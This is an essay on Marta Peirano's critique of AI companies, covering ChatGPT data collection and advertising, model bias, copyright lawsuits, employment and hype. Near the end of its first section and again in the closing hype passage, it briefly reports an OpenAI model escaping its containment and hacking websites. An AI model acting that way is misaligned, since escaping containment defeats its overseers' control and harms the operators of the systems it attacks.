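# Marta Peirano on generative AI, ChatGPT and the power of AI companies

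## Who Marta Peirano is and where her criticism of AI comes from

Marta Peirano (Madrid, 1975) is a Spanish journalist and essayist who writes about technology and power. She is a columnist for the newspaper *El País*, has a section called "Post-tecnocracia" on Spanish public radio (RNE), and wrote *El enemigo conoce el sistema* ("The enemy knows the system"), a 2019 book about surveillance and manipulation on the internet. Since ChatGPT made generative AI a mass product, she has applied the book's argument to it. She argues mainly that the problem with AI is less the technology than the few companies that own it, and what they and the governments they work with do with it.

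In 2023 Peirano said she had worked in journalism for almost thirty years. According to Rodrigo Petronio, who assessed her 2019 book for New Spanish Books, a guide to new titles from Spain, she founded the culture section of the online newspaper eldiario.es, headed its culture and technology coverage and was its deputy director. She also co-directed Copyfight, an initiative on alternatives to conventional copyright, and co-founded the Berlin branches of Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and programmers, and Cryptoparty, whose volunteers teach the public to encrypt their messages. Kalandraka, which publishes the 2019 book in Galician, describes her as a specialist in free culture, the movement for works that anyone may copy and adapt.

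In 2015, after writing about automata and systems of notation, she published *El pequeño libro rojo del activista en la red*, an introduction to cryptography for newsrooms, whistleblowers and dissidents. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, wrote the foreword. After the 2019 book, she published *Contra el futuro* in 2022.

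People often call Peirano a Luddite. In March 2026 she told El hilo, a podcast from Radio Ambulante Studios, that this amuses her because she has given her whole life to technology. She came early to the free-software scene, whose programmers publish their code so that anyone can read, change and share it, and where she watched gifted people build things meant to benefit as many others as possible. She sees the digital platforms as a small part of technology, but says that in everyday speech "technology" came to mean the internet, "the internet" came to mean Instagram, Twitter and Google, and now everything is AI. She objects to one line of development, which she says a small group hijacked and turned into an arms race that needs impossible quantities of resources. She would rather see AI built publicly and collectively, as she says the internet was.

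This shows that she doesn't dislike machines, but her criticism could still be wrong. A lifelong enthusiast can misjudge a new technology, and someone whose views were shaped by free software may be quick to see corporate capture wherever the code is closed. The Luddite label may also fit her better than she acknowledges. Eliezer Budasoff, the podcast's host, explains that the original Luddites were a workers' movement that smashed looms and other machines that employers were using to eliminate their trades. By his account, they too objected to how machines were being used.

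### The argument of *El enemigo conoce el sistema*

The book's title comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. He advised designers of ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Peirano reverses the maxim, arguing that the people who built the internet's services are the enemy because they know how those services work and their users do not.

Her publisher's summary of *El enemigo conoce el sistema* begins by describing the network as servers, switches, satellites, antennas, routers and fibre-optic cables, controlled by ever fewer companies. Almost everyone sees only an interface, which they adopt because it is convenient and often free. In an interview with Adolfo Moreno (2019) for the Spanish magazine La Marea, Peirano said the term "the cloud" should arouse suspicion because it makes people imagine their data floating in a kind of ether.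 She said the real infrastructure is used for control and for recording data.

Platforms therefore use convenience to draw people in. Peirano told Moreno that platforms exist to extract data and that addiction is only a tool for doing so, because extraction works best on people who stay glued to the screen. Her example was a garage camera. A household can hire a security firm, or it can buy Amazon's camera for four dollars and pay nothing for the first 80 months. These figures look exaggerated. Amazon then has cameras everywhere working for it for free, much as bloggers once did for Google.

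Peirano then moves from data to power over people. Whoever holds the records can find a person and can also try to influence how that person thinks. As Petronio describes it, the book draws here on behaviourist psychology and likens social networks to a Skinner box, the cage in which an animal learns to press a lever for a reward. Its last part is about an endless propaganda machine. Some online reviewers complained that Peirano sees manipulation everywhere. Petronio disagrees, but he partly concedes their point when he argues that critical emphasis naturally enlarges the dark side of a subject. It is also easy to show that a company with enough data can locate someone, but much harder to show that it can change what that person believes or how she votes.

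In Peirano's account, states get access to personal data through companies. Her example in 2019 was Palantir, a US firm whose software joins existing databases so that an agency can search health, traffic, immigration and bank records in one place. She told Moreno that, thanks to Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, Donald Trump could find people he had stripped of their nationality and put them in migrant detention. In *El hilo* she traced the partnership between states and companies back to Snowden, whose disclosures, she says, revealed that free mail, messaging and storage services were tentacles of the US defence department. Her claim goes further than Snowden's documents, which showed that the NSA obtained users' data from sometimes unwilling companies, partly through legal orders, and tapped some of their traffic without telling them.

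Peirano defined her subject, the relation between technology and power, in a November 2023 interview with Ezzio Ramos (2023) for the Peruvian newspaper *La República*. She said it is about how technologies and infrastructures are "used to exercise power over small or large groups of people". Her first example was a husband or wife who uses technology to watch a partner and children, and her second was a government that watches its population or controls one group within it. Because the definition depends on who uses a tool on whom, rather than on a particular company or device, it was easy to apply to a new tool.

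### Generative AI, ChatGPT and the Spanish press

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from large collections of existing material. A large language model does this with text. During training, it estimates how likely each possible next word in a passage is (strictly, each next fragment of a word). A program compares the estimate with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that word slightly more likely. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can write fluent prose on almost any subject. Further training, in which people write or rate sample answers, makes it work as an assistant.

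A model's training data is the material it learns from. In *El hilo*, Peirano says that AI learns from our past and that, because its great skill is repeating patterns, it will repeat racist and sexist ones at scale. Developers use the later rounds of training partly to suppress such patterns, with imperfect success. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. It matters to her argument because its cost means that only a small number of companies can build the largest models.

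OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using technology that already existed. Google researchers had presented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Programmers could already use OpenAI's earlier models, but ChatGPT let anyone with a browser type a question and get an essay back. It also changed how companies behaved. MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI orgullo y poder*, credits the launch with setting off an AI arms race, the same image Peirano uses.

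Spanish newspapers took up the subject at once. Andrés Ortega Garrido, a linguist at the University of Bergamo, examined the coverage in *El País* for a chapter of *IA, educación y medios de comunicación* (2024), edited by Almazán-López, Cabanés-Cacho and Bumbury. He gathered 40 texts from November 2022 to November 2023, totalling about 40,000 words: thirty news reports, six opinion articles, three interviews and an editorial. He then used software to find keywords, words that appear far more often in these texts than in a very large sample of general Spanish. Leaving aside names and most English terms, he sorted the keywords by tone, and the negative ones clearly outnumbered the positive. The negative keywords included "deepfakes", "disinformation", "bias" and "apocalyptic". The positive ones were little more than "utopian" and *vertebrador* ("unifying"), which described design rather than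 AI.

The tilt rests on small counts, since many of the keywords occur only two or three times in the whole collection. The phrases "risk of artificial intelligence" and "advantage of artificial intelligence" occur three times each. A journalist who reports a quarrel between utopians and catastrophists also adds to both counts without taking a side. The themes are more informative. Ortega Garrido found that security came up most, that the effect on jobs was among the most contested questions, and that law and authorship also figured. Ownership of the systems, where Peirano begins, is not among the main themes he reports. His study describes the debate around her but cannot show her part in it, because he prints no list of the 40 texts and none of the five *El País* articles in his bibliography is hers.

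### How her emphasis moved

All of Peirano's remarks on AI below come from interviews rather than her *El País* columns. The dates are those of the interviews, and she may well have written the same things earlier.

Her first datable public appearance on these themes after ChatGPT's launch was a conversation in Barcelona on 26 February 2023 with Francesca Bria, an economist who advises governments on digital policy. Minerva's *La más artificial de las inteligencias* (2023) lists the event, but the magazine printed a separate interview with Bria rather than the conversation, so it doesn't include what Peirano said.

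By the time she spoke to Ramos that November, Peirano had two worries. One was that ChatGPT continued the business of the social platforms, taking its users' data in return for a cheap or free service. The other was fake content, since AI models could now produce credible disinformation at no cost. She was troubled most by pornography made without consent, which she said made up 99% of "this synthetic content". That share is plausible for deepfake videos, but it cannot be right for AI-generated material in general, most of which is ordinary text and pictures. She had in mind a real case in which boys in Spain had made such images of dozens of their classmates, some of them 11 years old.

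Peirano told Ramos that every new technology, from the telegraph to atomic energy, brings a period in which horrible things happen because society has not yet developed the "antibodies" to manage it. She expected the next generation to be better prepared. She advised ordinary citizens to put down the phone and talk to their neighbours.

In March 2026 Peirano's criticism focused on the state. El hilo had invited her to discuss AI as a weapon. A month earlier Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to let the Pentagon use them for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Peirano said the alliance between technology companies and government had not changed since Snowden, but the infrastructure had spread from people's pockets into their cities, and AI now allowed it to work in real time.

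She again uses Palantir to explain this. Its software combined government records that had been kept in incompatible formats, which left agencies with more material than their analysts could read. A model such as Claude processes the data as they arrive and draws conclusions immediately, where analysts might have needed a month. The older surveillance system collected data and used part of it to sell advertising and, later, propaganda. Peirano thinks the new system's ability to interpret events and act while they unfold "changes everything".

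Some of that was inference, and she did not always say so. She told Budasoff that the speed of recent US military operations suggested that Claude's abilities were perhaps already in use, but that nobody outside could know. A few minutes later she argued that its use was known, because only an AI model could analyse data so fast and Claude was the only one the government had. The second argument is weak, because armed forces were automating the analysis of surveillance data before chatbots existed. She also said that the government had acknowledged using Claude, whereas Budasoff attributed the report about Venezuela to the *Wall Street Journal*.

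It is hard to tell how much her views had changed and how much the difference came from the questions she was asked. She had already talked about Palantir and the pursuit of migrants in the 2019 interview with Moreno, and she would be expected to talk about weapons in an episode on that subject. The claim about speed does seem to be new.

Her radio section has since covered a different kind of problem. On 6 September 2026, according to RTVE's *Post-tecnocracia con Marta Peirano*, she discussed the aftermath of OpenAI's late-July announcement that one of its models had escaped its containment environment and hacked several websites. An incident like this is awkward for a criticism centred on owners, because the model did something its owner had tried to prevent. A defender of Peirano's view could answer that OpenAI still chose to build the model and decided how to contain it.

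## ChatGPT as a platform that collects data and shapes answers

A platform is a digital service that stands between users and what they want to do, and earns money from that position, often through data or advertising. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, Peirano told Ramos that ChatGPT was the next platform.

Peirano thought time was running out for the older platforms. The US Justice Department had taken Google to court over its treatment of competitors, and prosecutors from 41 states were suing Meta for deliberately harming children's mental health. She said ChatGPT was a more specialised version of the same bargain, in which a company offers a free or very cheap service that lets people do something they couldn't do before. In return, it keeps their data, learns everything they do and makes money from that knowledge however it likes. She said the free and paid versions of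 ChatGPT both kept the data.

Peirano said every AI company wants its model to become people's interface for everything, including banking, errands, seeing the doctor and work. She compared this to the ring that rules all the others in *The Lord of the Rings*. She argued that earlier platforms had people's communications, but a chatbot gets their most intimate thoughts because it offers a voice that listens and understands. Someone with such a voice to talk to, in her view, no longer needs a million followers. She thought lonely people would readily turn to chatbots, and she blamed an epidemic of loneliness on inequality and the platforms themselves. She expected a darker period in which one or more platforms would still know everything about their users, but the users would no longer have the large groups in which they had organised social movements.

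The first step of her argument has not held up. Meta reported about 3.5 billion daily users across its apps in 2025, some 400 million more than when she spoke. But little else in her argument depends on that step, since OpenAI can strike the same bargain whether or not it replaces Meta.

### What OpenAI does with conversations

Peirano was right about how much ChatGPT collects. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) covers prompts, uploaded files, images and audio, the features a person uses and when, the device and its rough location. It also covers the phone's address book, if the user connects it, and browsing data from Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Some employees and contractors may read conversations to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve the models. OpenAI advises people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review.

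OpenAI also trains its models on conversations, alongside the published work of writers and artists. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) explains that the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in this material before training. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Users have to find the setting to turn it off, and doing so excludes only new conversations from training. For business customers, sharing is off by default.

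| Account | Trains on chats by default | Shows advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes, unless the user accepts lower limits |
| Go (the cheaper paid plan) | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes |
| Plus and Pro | Yes, with an opt-out | No |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

Peirano is right that paying users give up data, if they are individuals who keep the default settings. Even on the most expensive personal plan, individuals have to opt out of having their data used for training, while companies are excluded by default. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal basis for this training. Under EU law, this lets a company process personal data without asking first, provided that its reasons outweigh the person's rights, though users may object.

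### Advertising in ChatGPT

When Peirano gave the interview, ChatGPT carried no advertising. OpenAI earned its revenue from subscriptions and from fees paid by businesses that used its models. It used conversations to improve a product it sold, which is different from trading on everything it knew about its users. Peirano described ChatGPT as already doing the latter, more than two years before it did.

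OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, with adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. Its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), gives the example of someone who is researching recipes and sees an advertisement for meal kits. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation. The system compares this with each advertisement's text, the page it links to and hints from the advertiser. It then ranks the candidates by relevance and bid, and shows the top-ranked one below the answer with a label. If the user has left personalisation on, the system can also use past chats and ChatGPT's stored memories of them.

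OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but never the conversations. It also says that advertisements don't appear near talk of health or politics and don't influence answers. Personalised advertisements were not available at first in the European Economic Area, which includes Spain, so users there got advertisements based on the current conversation. Users elsewhere also get these if they turn personalisation off. Users on the Free plan can remove advertisements altogether, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

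OpenAI says that it never sells user data. This answers Peirano less well than it seems to, because Google and Meta also grew rich without selling data. They keep the data, use it to identify likely customers, and charge advertisers to reach them, as OpenAI now does. Peirano's phrase "however it likes" is still too strong, since OpenAI has committed to rules that users can see and partly control.

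But those rules leave OpenAI room to expand. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that a US policy dated 30 April was the first to state that OpenAI receives purchase records from advertisers and shares some user information with outside marketing partners. By the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) described its pixel, code on an advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there, as an important foundation for measuring and improving advertising campaigns. Pixels are a standard tool of the social platforms. OpenAI, which in February had promised guardrails against narrow targeting, had also added "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually let advertisers target lists of particular people.

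OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. In October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and offered ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes the company's finance chief as saying that ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, when online sales inflate such figures. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Advertising therefore brings in roughly 4% to 6% of the total, whereas Meta earns almost all of its revenue from ads.

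That difference affects incentives, because a company that gets most of its revenue from fees can lose money by alarming the people who pay them. Peirano accused social networks of optimising for the time people spend on them, and OpenAI says it doesn't do this with ChatGPT. But OpenAI's total revenue had barely changed in two months while advertising was growing fast, which gave it a reason to rely more on advertising.

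Her claim about private thoughts gets some support from OpenAI's August announcement, in which the company tells advertisers that people explain to ChatGPT what they want to accomplish, what matters to them and what constraints they face. She overstated the contrast with older platforms, because people had been typing their illnesses, debts and fears into Google for two decades. Still, a search query is only a few words long, and a conversation usually includes the person's reasons as well.

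### Whether chatbots replace other people

Two randomised studies from 2025 test the fear that a chatbot will take the place of human company. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI recruited 981 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, states that the researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

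People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. This seems to support Peirano, but the researchers controlled only the kind of chatbot and the minimum amount of use, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how ChatGPT itself affects people's social lives.

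The other study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did have such a group. It assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or playing word games. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. Participants who most wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends.

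Ten minutes a day for three weeks is light use, and a slow withdrawal from friends could take years to show. The evidence so far doesn't support a general claim that chatbots replace people, though it gives reason to worry about heavy users.

Neither study examines the last step of Peirano's argument, the loss of groups in which people organise. Loneliness is a poor proxy for that loss, because a person can confide in a chatbot every night and still go to union meetings. Speaking to Ramos, Peirano mourned the groups that social networks had made possible, but a few minutes later she complained that these networks pull people away from their neighbours and into a community that exists only on the platform. Perhaps she thinks such a community is better than none. If so, a chatbot is a political danger mainly to people whose only groups are online.

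### Why she thinks AI cannot be neutral

In March 2026, on El hilo, Budasoff asked Peirano about people who accept whatever ChatGPT tells them, including medical advice, or who check facts with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Peirano replied that for twenty years people learned to treat Google's search engine as neutral and to assume that the first result came first because it was the best. Amazon's customers assumed the same until its internal auction broke down. Now a shopper who types the exact name of a product gets similar ones from sellers who paid more. People bring these habits to a system that seems to contain the whole internet. They believe that mistakes come from missing data, so a machine with all the data can't be wrong. She said they imagine a technology without owners or aims that floats above the world like God.

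Experiments support the first part. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they searched, and secretly reversed the order of Google's results for some of them. Those students still favoured the top of the list, even though the more relevant pages were now at the bottom.

Peirano exaggerated when she added that everything on Google's first page is paid for. Advertisers bid for the entries that Google marks as sponsored, and many searches bring up no advertisements at all. Google takes no payment for the other entries, usually called organic results, which it ranks automatically using relevance, links from other sites and many other signals. Website owners do spend heavily to move their pages up the ranking, but that money goes to consultants and writers.

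Google's shopping service would have been a better example for her to use. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying the service prominently in search results while demoting its rivals, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. A ranking can favour its owner without anyone buying a position, and so can a chatbot. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Whoever controls those instructions can bias millions of answers at once, and users would notice only if the change were as clumsy as this one.

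Peirano's other reason for denying that AI is neutral is that models repeat the patterns of the human past, which applies even when a developer wants only the truth. She expected models to repeat people's racism, sexism, taste for scandal and blind spots. From this she concluded that AI will never be perfect and will certainly never be the tool that brings people closer to the truth.

Evidence supports Peirano on prejudice. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues examined eight models that had already been trained to behave well. Such models tend to reject stereotypes when asked about them directly, so the researchers adapted an indirect test from psychology. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, with a list of words about home and work, and told it to put one of the names beside each word. They also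 had it choose between people for particular roles. Across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, they found widespread bias in the same direction as society's. GPT-4, for example, tended to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names for supervisory posts.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, several generations ago, so the size of the bias may be different now. Most conversations also don't force a model to choose between two names, although sorting job applications is quite similar. It should still be true that a model can pass the obvious test for prejudice and fail a less obvious one, so how far a developer's assurance that it has removed the bias can be trusted depends on which tests it ran.

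### Where "never closer to the truth" fails

Her conclusion about truth, however, was plainly false in mathematics seven months after she stated it. In October 2026, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. The models could not have copied the proof, because no human had found one. A day after finding it, the company had a version in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI published both the proof and the Lean version on 26 October, so others can run the check themselves instead of taking the company's word for it.

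Medicine offers a less perfect but still useful check. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work, and a person typing symptoms into ChatGPT at home is not using MAI-DxO. But medical advice was one of the examples Budasoff had put to Peirano, and in this study a system that learned from the medical record was right more often than the doctors.

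She wrongly infers that a model that repeats patterns must also repeat errors. A model can combine old patterns in ways nobody has tried, and if an external check rejects the failures, the remaining results can be both new and true. Developers also use such checks during training. The model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer, and the developers adjust the parameters to favour whatever worked. The model then still starts from what people have recorded, but is no longer limited to it.

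This remedy works only if someone can check the answer without relying on the same prejudices. That is possible for a proof and usually for a diagnosis, but not for the question of whether Julia or Ben should run the department. An employer could score a model against past promotions, but if earlier managers passed over women, the model would score highest by doing the same. Even in medicine, a system that is right in 83% of cases overall may be right less often for some groups of patients than for others.

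## Copyright, labour and AI hype

In her interviews, Peirano said far less about copyright and jobs than about data and surveillance. Neither Ramos in 2023 nor Budasoff in 2026 asked her about the use of books, pictures and music to train models, and she didn't raise it. She spoke only briefly about jobs. More of what she said relates to AI hype, the exaggerated promises or warnings about AI that help to attract money, customers or political favour.

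### Copyright

Peirano said on El hilo that AI repeats the patterns of the past. She was explaining prejudice, but her description also matters in copyright law, where much depends on whether a model repeats its training data or makes something new from it. Her past in the free-culture movement doesn't show which side she would take in the copyright dispute. Someone with that history might welcome a right to learn from any published work, or might resent companies that take freely from everyone and then sell access to a closed model.

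The companies argue that a model extracts patterns from the works it learns from, much as a reader picks up grammar and style, and uses them to write something else rather than republish the works. In the United States this argument relies on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Copying that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", counts in the copier's favour.

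Jiménez Cardona (2024), a legal scholar at the University of Barcelona, examined this defence, focusing on the Warhol case. In 2023 the US Supreme Court decided that Andy Warhol's foundation could not rely on fair use when it licensed his portrait of the singer Prince to a magazine. Warhol had worked from a photograph, and the photographer also licensed her pictures to magazines. Because the purpose was the same, Warhol's new style was not enough to make the use fair. An AI company's defence is therefore stronger if its model does something books don't do than if people use the model's output in place of the books.

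In June 2025 Judge William Alsup accepted the companies' argument in a case three writers had brought against Anthropic in San Francisco. Nicorvo (2026), in *A Clanker of a Creator*, writes that Anthropic built a library of more than seven million books to train Claude. Many were copies from pirate sites such as LibGen. According to Electron Libre's *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Alsup ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use but did not extend this protection to pirated works. Anthropic then faced a trial over how it had obtained its copies. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so half a million books could in theory have cost Anthropic $75 billion.

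Anthropic settled the lawsuit in September for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. JURIST's *Anthropic agrees to $1.5B settlement in AI piracy lawsuit* (2025) reports that this amounts to roughly $3,000 for each of an estimated 500,000 books, and that the Authors Guild, which represents thousands of writers, welcomed the settlement. A federal judge has since approved it, according to a Reuters report in Nexa's *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

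Anthropic paid the settlement for pirating books, not for training on them. At $20 a copy, the same 500,000 books would have cost about $10 million, and on Alsup's reasoning the company could then have trained on them without permission. Anthropic could afford the settlement, having announced $13 billion of new investment three days earlier, but a university or a volunteer project could not have.

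Two days after Alsup's ruling, another San Francisco judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but on the narrower ground that they had not produced enough evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works even if it copies none of the originals.

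European law has no general doctrine of fair use. A 2019 directive allows text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns) on works that the user can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. Romero Romero (2026), in *Minería de textos y datos e inteligencia artificial*, calls this a new field of tension in copyright.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that the exception did not protect OpenAI. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. The judges reasoned that the lyrics must be stored in the model's parameters, and that storing them is copying rather than analysis. They held OpenAI liable for damages but did not set an amount, and OpenAI could still appeal.

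A week earlier, in a case the photo agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the High Court in London had ruled that the company's image-generating model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because models memorise some material, especially passages that recur often in the training data, and keep only general patterns from the rest. Peirano's description of a machine that repeats fits the nine songs much better than the mathematical proofs of 2026.

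Spain adopted the European exception in 2021. In November 2024 its Ministry of Culture proposed a decree that would have let collecting societies license works for AI training, including works by creators who had never joined them, unless those creators opted out. Many creators objected that the ministry was giving away their consent, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025. Creators could still reserve their rights under the European exception, but this gives little protection to a writer whose books have already been used to train a model, or to one whose work circulates on websites she doesn't control.

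### Jobs

Peirano told Ramos that newspapers had lost much of their money, dismissed experienced journalists and replaced them with people who were perhaps better at moving content on social networks but worse at telling false news from true. She said journalism had been in crisis since she joined her first newspaper, and she did not blame AI. Her own career illustrates the crisis, since CCCB's *Marta Peirano* lists her as a former head of culture at *ADN*, a free daily that closed in 2011.

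Peirano was hopeful about some digital tools. Architects, designers, artists and even musicians were using them to reconstruct events such as the fall of a bomb, which she thought took journalism much further. She advised young reporters to stop watching Twitter in the newsroom and learn to work with satellite data.

In 2026, on El hilo, she mentioned labour only in passing, when she described a model doing the work of government surveillance analysts. She also pointed out that the US military had selected targets very fast in one recent operation without extra staff. She took for granted that AI can already do skilled office work on a large scale, though she didn't offer a theory of employment.

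In 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, a program that carries out coding tasks by itself. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version came to more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Five engineers paid $200,000 each would cost $1 million for one year, so the saving is large even after adding the wages GitHub did pay. However, the estimate is the engineer's own, and GitHub sells the kind of tool he used.

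Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got much less flattering results when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, giving OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

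The two results are compatible. A programmer who rewrites software can compare the new version with the old one and run tests to see whether something broke. No such test exists for identifying the most important finding in a report. An employer may also accept work below Epoch's standard if it costs a fraction of a salary, as Peirano says newspapers did when they replaced their experienced staff. Her advice about satellites looks less safe than it did in 2023, because two Claude models have reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, a subject that Epoch's researchers study largely through satellite images.

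In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll data on millions of American workers to compare jobs whose tasks AI can do, such as programming and customer service, with jobs it hardly touches, such as nursing assistance. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022, even when they compared workers within the same firm. Older workers in the exposed jobs kept their positions. Rising interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the fall at technology firms, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those firms.

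Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no comparable effect in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours in any of the eleven. Denmark may differ from the United States, and both studies predate the agents that rewrote GitHub's software.

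Peirano told Ramos that newspapers dismissed veterans and hired cheaper newcomers. American employers that use AI seem to do the opposite, keeping veterans and hiring fewer beginners. If the American pattern holds, young reporters would be at greater risk than Peirano's former colleagues.

### Hype

In the El hilo interview, Budasoff said that dystopian coverage of AI helps the millionaires in charge of it, because a sense of imminence gives them permission never to slow down. Readers could easily credit Peirano with this remark, but she didn't take up the point. She answered that she finds AI hugely exciting, and later complained that the people who steer the technology also steer the media. That is partly true, since Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post* and Elon Musk owns X, but *El País* has published her column for years.

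Critics of AI hype often conflate three claims: that companies overstate what AI can do, that they advertise its dangers for their own gain, and that talk of the future hides present harm.

In these interviews, Peirano does not argue that AI is weaker than its makers say, and her alarm about surveillance depends on AI working. She sometimes claims more than the companies do. She told Budasoff, for example, that one man with one firm can now build an atomic bomb, go to the Moon and Mars, pick up his girlfriend and come back. The joke makes a serious point about concentrated wealth, but nobody has done most of those things.

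Investors may well have paid too much. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman sees AI bubble forming as industry spending surge* reports that OpenAI's chief executive compared their enthusiasm to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. OpenAI was unprofitable at the time, and the launch of GPT-5 had met with scepticism. The company then expected $20 billion in annual recurring revenue, and by late 2026 its revenue was running at about two and a half times that figure. A company can still be overpriced when its product works, as many internet firms were in 1999. The proofs of 2026 refute the idea that AI's abilities are mostly advertising, but Epoch's test gives employers reason to doubt anyone who promises to replace their whole staff.

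**Danger as advertising.** This suspicion has some precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, saying that it feared misuse. The decision drew wide press coverage, and nine months later the company released the model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2025 OpenAI used a warning of national danger to ask the US government for a rule that would save the company a great deal of money. It said the AI race with China would effectively be over if American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work.

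OpenAI has been less consistent on licensing AI models. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, a requirement that would have burdened newcomers most. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

Peirano seems to think the fear of AI is sincere, at least at Anthropic. In an account much like Anthropic's own, she told Budasoff that the company's founder, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because he thought it neglected safety, and that Anthropic then proved it could keep its principles and still build the best model on the market.

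The argument intensified again in Spain after OpenAI announced its model's escape in late July 2026. In *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, Villarreal (2026) covered a press briefing where experts discussed the panic over AI. The article also cited an OpenAI cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Peirano's radio section of 6 September dealt with the aftermath of the escape, but RTVE gives only her subject, not whether she thought the alarm was justified.

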